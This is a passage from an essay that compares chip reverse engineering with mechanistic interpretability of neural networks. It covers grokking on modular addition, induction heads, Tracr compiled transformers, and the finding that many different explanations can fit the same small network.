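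Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is a stricter standard than reverse engineers use, since nobody could explain OpenTitan that briefly. The examples from other sciences are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that nobody studies living things by starting from subatomic particles, but biologists do divide organisms into organs and cells, which are nested parts. The example supports choosing a higher level of description, which a hierarchy would provide. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working top-down, looking for patterns of activity across many neurons, and researchers also look for subspace modules in such patterns.

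Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that seemed important, their small model lost much of what it had learned late in training. A chip's source code is compact without this kind of loss. A network might have only an approximate compact description, which would be least reliable for the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

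Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the practical returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. After months of work, researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but the group performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. By contrast, Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories is rising fast. Neither set of results shows whether networks have modules, because researchers can succeed or fail at explaining a single neuron or circuit whatever the rest of the network is like.

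### An algorithm that nobody designed

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network to show that a compact description can exist without a designer. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It is a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights, going by its dimensions. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs, but it took around 10,000 passes through the data to answer the remaining pairs correctly as well. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

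Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. Its first weight matrix converts each number *a* into cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), which are the coordinates of a point that has taken *a* steps around a circle. The size of a step is

*w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113

where *k* is a whole number. Because 113 steps always make *k* complete turns, 120 steps end at the same point as 7 steps. The middle of the network then combines the two inputs according to a standard identity:

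cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for several values of *k*. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. With only one value of *k*, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, leaving a very narrow margin. Different values of *k* give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores widens the margin.

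The network relies on five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues then tested the formula by changing the network. The sines and cosines for the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the activity of the 512 neurons, and the table shows how the changes affected the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
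|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activity of 433 neurons with a formula | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions leaves nothing useful. Keeping only those directions halves the loss, so the rest of the activity was slightly harmful.

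This is a strong counterexample to the idea that only designed systems have readable algorithms. It is weaker evidence about large models, because modular addition has a short rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference also holds here, since one line of code could replace the network's 226,000 weights. Recognizing a pedestrian is a different kind of task, and they quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that people would have solved it long ago if simple rules were enough. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their network solves its task with a single circuit, that larger models have more and larger circuits, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

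The network also has very little hierarchy. The 433 neurons fall into groups by frequency, and the 44 neurons in the group for *k* = 14 influence the answer only through that frequency. But all the groups help to compute the same sum, so an experimenter cannot disable one task and leave another intact. Nanda and colleagues report no smaller parts inside the groups. They could explain the network because it follows a mathematical pattern that they could describe without dividing the network into subtasks. Weight decay, which produced no modules in the experiments by Qian and colleagues, mattered here because the networks never generalized without it or some other form of regularization.

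The right pattern can be hard to recognize. When researchers applied the Fourier analysis used for modular addition to networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime, they found that nearly all frequencies were in use. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes exact analysis of operations other than addition as challenging, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms specific to modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that multiplication only looked complicated because researchers had used the version of the transform that suits addition.

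The solution relies on the rule that multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has its own exponent. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power of 3, which is 5, the same result as 12 − 7. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons formed clear groups. An analyst who had stopped in 2024 might have concluded that the network had no readable structure.

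### Expected parts and a smaller search

A library of parts is useful to a hardware analyst because engineers reuse the same ones. Interpretability researchers could build a similar library if training kept producing the same parts. The best-known candidate is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a document and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers induction heads promising because they appear in models of various sizes, at similar stages of training, and together with another head that attends to the previous word.

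Trott tested a simpler part, a head that attends to the word or word piece immediately before the current one. The tests covered nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The heads were less consistent in where they appeared. Trott measured only what they attended to, which is necessary but not sufficient to establish their function. These results are a good start for a library of parts, but a previous-word head is about as basic as a single gate.

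Larger parts may recur less reliably. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines a task in which a model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this, while Pythia models use a different one. Sun and Toneva's method compares models without identifying their algorithms. It alters components outside a model's circuit to produce variants that should still work the same way. It then checks whether a second model's activations resemble a variant's as closely as the first model's own do. A score near 1 means the method cannot distinguish the two models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. An analyst who learned this circuit from GPT-2 would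 therefore look for the wrong part in Pythia.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) are more confident that networks have reusable parts. In *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality*, they write that modern networks "decompose into coherent sub-circuits corresponding to reusable functions or concepts". They also argue that researchers can edit and merge models because particular skills depend on limited sets of weights. But they cite a 2021 study by Csordás and colleagues in which networks developed specialized parts but mostly failed to reuse them. They acknowledge that module boundaries are not local in the raw weights, so an analyst could not find them just by examining neighbouring weights.

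Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, treat the matter as unsettled. They list four core assumptions of interpretability research:

- features correspond to directions in activity
- features and circuits belong to particular components
- each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs
- complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones

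They want a theory of training that defines these assumptions precisely and works out when they hold. They also note that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that current methods for dividing networks into parts lack a solid theoretical basis, but that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Hardware analysts can largely take the last two assumptions on the list for granted, because they know how engineers work.

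The architecture narrows the search somewhat. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so a computation that copies a word from earlier in the text must involve at least one head. But Bushnaq and colleagues found that heads are not reliable boundaries.

Structure in the data can help more, because it suggests what a network has to compute. Modular addition was a favourable case, since mathematicians already knew how to represent it as rotation. For ordinary text, Sun and Toneva describe proposing candidate algorithms as highly ad hoc. They compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech, a simpler task. The similarity score was 0.48 for text in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mainly on grammar. This suggests which predictions might share a process with the simpler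 task, but not which components carry it out.

### Networks with a written program

Researchers can recreate the missing answer by writing a program and converting it into a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this. The programs are written in RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on single positions become blocks of neurons, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. A program can include a smaller program. For example, a program that sorts any list of numbers can first make repeated numbers slightly different and then use a simpler sorting program. Compiled transformers are therefore the one kind of network with a hierarchy that somebody wrote.

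One of Tracr's example programs calculates the fraction of letters so far that are *x*. For the text *xacx*, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a block of neurons marks each *x* with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to those of every other variable. An interpretability tool that cannot find the two steps in this network has clearly failed.

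Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled networks by making the variables share fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network had 14 dimensions and worked almost as well with six. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seems to have represented the position as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues could therefore no longer treat the program as an exact answer to how the network worked. Chip researchers have the same problem when synthesis changes a module that still appears in the source code.

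*InterpBench* (2024) is another compromise. It contains 85 transformers that researchers trained to follow circuits from compiled networks, plus one that follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2. Training continued until, on the validation data, changing the variables inside each network had exactly the effects its circuit predicted.

Other researchers have tried to reverse the compilation. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a model trained on pairs of compiled weights and programs to translate weights back into code. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Friedman and others instead restricted a transformer during training so that they could decompile the result into a readable program. A network restricted in this way is poor evidence about ordinary training, as are the sparse models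 of Gao and colleagues.

Sun and Toneva used hand-written transformers to check their comparison method. They wrote six programs that test whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its elements. They then generated 100 variants of each program. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method distinguishes broad strategies as well as exact programs. They could tell that these scores were right only because they had written the programs.

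Compiled networks are less realistic tests of interpretability methods than the test netlists used in hardware research. Chip researchers can run public source code through the same synthesis tools that produce commercial chips, so a test netlist closely resembles a real one. Engineers train language models rather than compiling them from programs. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models "a minimum bar". A method that fails on them is probably no good, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network.

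### How an analyst knows when to stop

A hardware analyst can measure progress by counting the gates that belong to an identified part, as Subramanyan and colleagues did. The analyst can also be certain what a small part does, because software can check every combination of inputs. Logic with six inputs has only 64. Once the parts account for all the gates and combine into the functions on the datasheet, not much remains to explain.

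Counting neurons or weights would be less informative, since each may take part in several computations. Interpretability researchers instead test whether their explanation predicts what the network does, including after they remove or replace some of its parts. These tests work very well when they cover every input. The modular addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and Nanda and colleagues could check their account against all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces has 2.5 billion possible inputs that are two items long, so researchers can test only a tiny sample of its inputs.

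Redundancy weakens the tests further. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. If removing a component does no harm, another component may have taken over its work, so researchers can't conclude that the removed component does nothing. Removals that cause harm can also mislead, as Jonas and Kording's experiments on a processor showed.

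Chip analysts without the source code also rely on behavioural tests, as Klix and colleagues did for the iPhone chip, but they know how many gates they have not explained.

### When several explanations fit

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations of the same network could pass. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

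The researchers used two common strategies. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

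Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. An analyst who counts both 1 and 2 as "true" will interpret the neuron as an OR gate, while one who counts only 2 as "true" will interpret it as an AND gate. Both interpretations fit the neuron's activations perfectly.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one could compute XOR as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". To test whether certain neurons hold an intermediate result such as "*a* or *b*", researchers run the network on one input, replace those neurons' activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm's intermediate results and the network's neurons, including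 some for each algorithm.

As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an analyst should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

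XOR has only four input combinations, so a network that computes it can be explained in unusually many ways. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks, which should rule out many explanations, but they also have far more neurons, which should allow more. No one has been able to list the candidate explanations for a large model. The closest attempt was on a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least that many.

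Chips have less of this ambiguity. The output of a logic gate has two fixed voltage ranges, and analysts can establish whether the gate computes AND or OR. The remaining ambiguity is about which gates belong together and what they are for, as with the two gates that could come from an adder or a comparison of sensors. In that case, only one answer is historically correct. The source code would settle it, and analysts without the code can look for evidence in datasheets, product descriptions and normal engineering practice.

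Nobody intended a particular division of a trained network, so there is no designer's intention to discover, but its training history may sometimes help. Nanda and colleagues analysed their network at many points during training. It memorized answers for about the first 1,400 passes, then gradually developed the five frequencies while its answers to new pairs were still poor, and finally lost the memorized answers as weight decay removed them. If two explanations fit a finished network equally well, saved copies from earlier in training might show that only one of the mechanisms developed as performance improved. If both developed together, the training history would not show which explanation is right.

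Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone looking for malicious circuitry on a chip needs to know what the gates do, but may not care which module they came from. Méloux and colleagues likewise think it is reasonable to require only that an explanation predict and control a network's behaviour. They compare this with physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different entities but make the same predictions. Two explanations of a network are interchangeable in this way only if they also agree about untested inputs, where safety researchers most need explanations.

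### Three kinds of network

How many chip methods remain useful depends on whether a network has modules and, if so, whether they consist of neurons or of overlapping or rotated directions. The table gives the outcome for several of these methods.

| Method for chips | Modules of neurons | Overlapping or rotated modules | No modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping elements by their connections | Works with strong weights and a null model | Works only after a change of coordinates | Finds groups without a function |
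| Matching parts to a library by function | Needs a new library and approximate matches | Needs a library of computations on directions | Fails |
| Assigning each element to one part | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Grouping by clock and control signals | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Recording and replaying signals | Works | Works | Works |

#### Modules made of neurons

The comparison with chips loses least if modules consist of neurons. At least some small networks have such modules, and Qian and colleagues found the modules in theirs with a comparison much like DANA's. Analysts could also remove one group of neurons at a time and draw a block diagram of the result.

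Some changes would still be necessary. A program can check a small logic circuit on every possible input, but neurons have continuous activations, so a match with a library can only be approximate. Ordinary feedforward networks and transformers also have nothing like a register's enable signal, which is one of the best clues on a chip.

#### Overlapping or rotated modules

If modules consist of directions, the analyst has to find suitable coordinates before using any method that groups parts. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, a linear map separated two tasks that no choice of neurons could separate. The right coordinates may also involve reordering the inputs, as in modular multiplication.

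The nearest equivalent on a chip is an FPGA lookup table that combines several operations. Klix and colleagues searched such tables for multiplexers, but they knew what a multiplexer was, and each table had only a few inputs. A layer of a neural network has infinitely many possible sets of coordinates, so a search needs controls like those of Saha and colleagues.

Once researchers have suitable parts, such as the subcomponents of Bushnaq and colleagues, they can group these parts by how they influence each other. But methods that assign each element to only one part would no longer work if modules overlap, because overlapping modules share neurons and often weights. For example, Subramanyan and colleagues' rule that components may not share gates would discard correct parts.

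#### No modules

In a network without modules, no set of neurons or directions would carry out one subtask separately from the others. Clustering programs would still return groups, but no group would have its own function. A library of known modules would have nothing to match, and no block diagram could replace the full list of weights.

If networks have no modules, analysing them might resemble studying Thompson's evolved circuit, where researchers could describe some regions but could not find the timing mechanism. With a neural network, the analyst would at least have every activation and weight, so no interactions would be hidden. The analyst could still trace how the network processed a particular input, as Klix and colleagues did in their simulation, and make statistical predictions about its behaviour.

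A network without modules could still have a compact explanation, as the modular addition network does. Researchers studying a language model could hope to find a similar regularity, but they could not learn which kind to look for from the model's architecture or from engineering practice.

It would also be hard to show that a network has no modules. A failed search rules out only the groupings and coordinates that the researchers tried. An analyst who finds no modules on a chip after a long search can reasonably suspect the method, because engineers almost certainly designed it with modules. The same result in a trained network could mean either that the method is poor or that the network has no modules.
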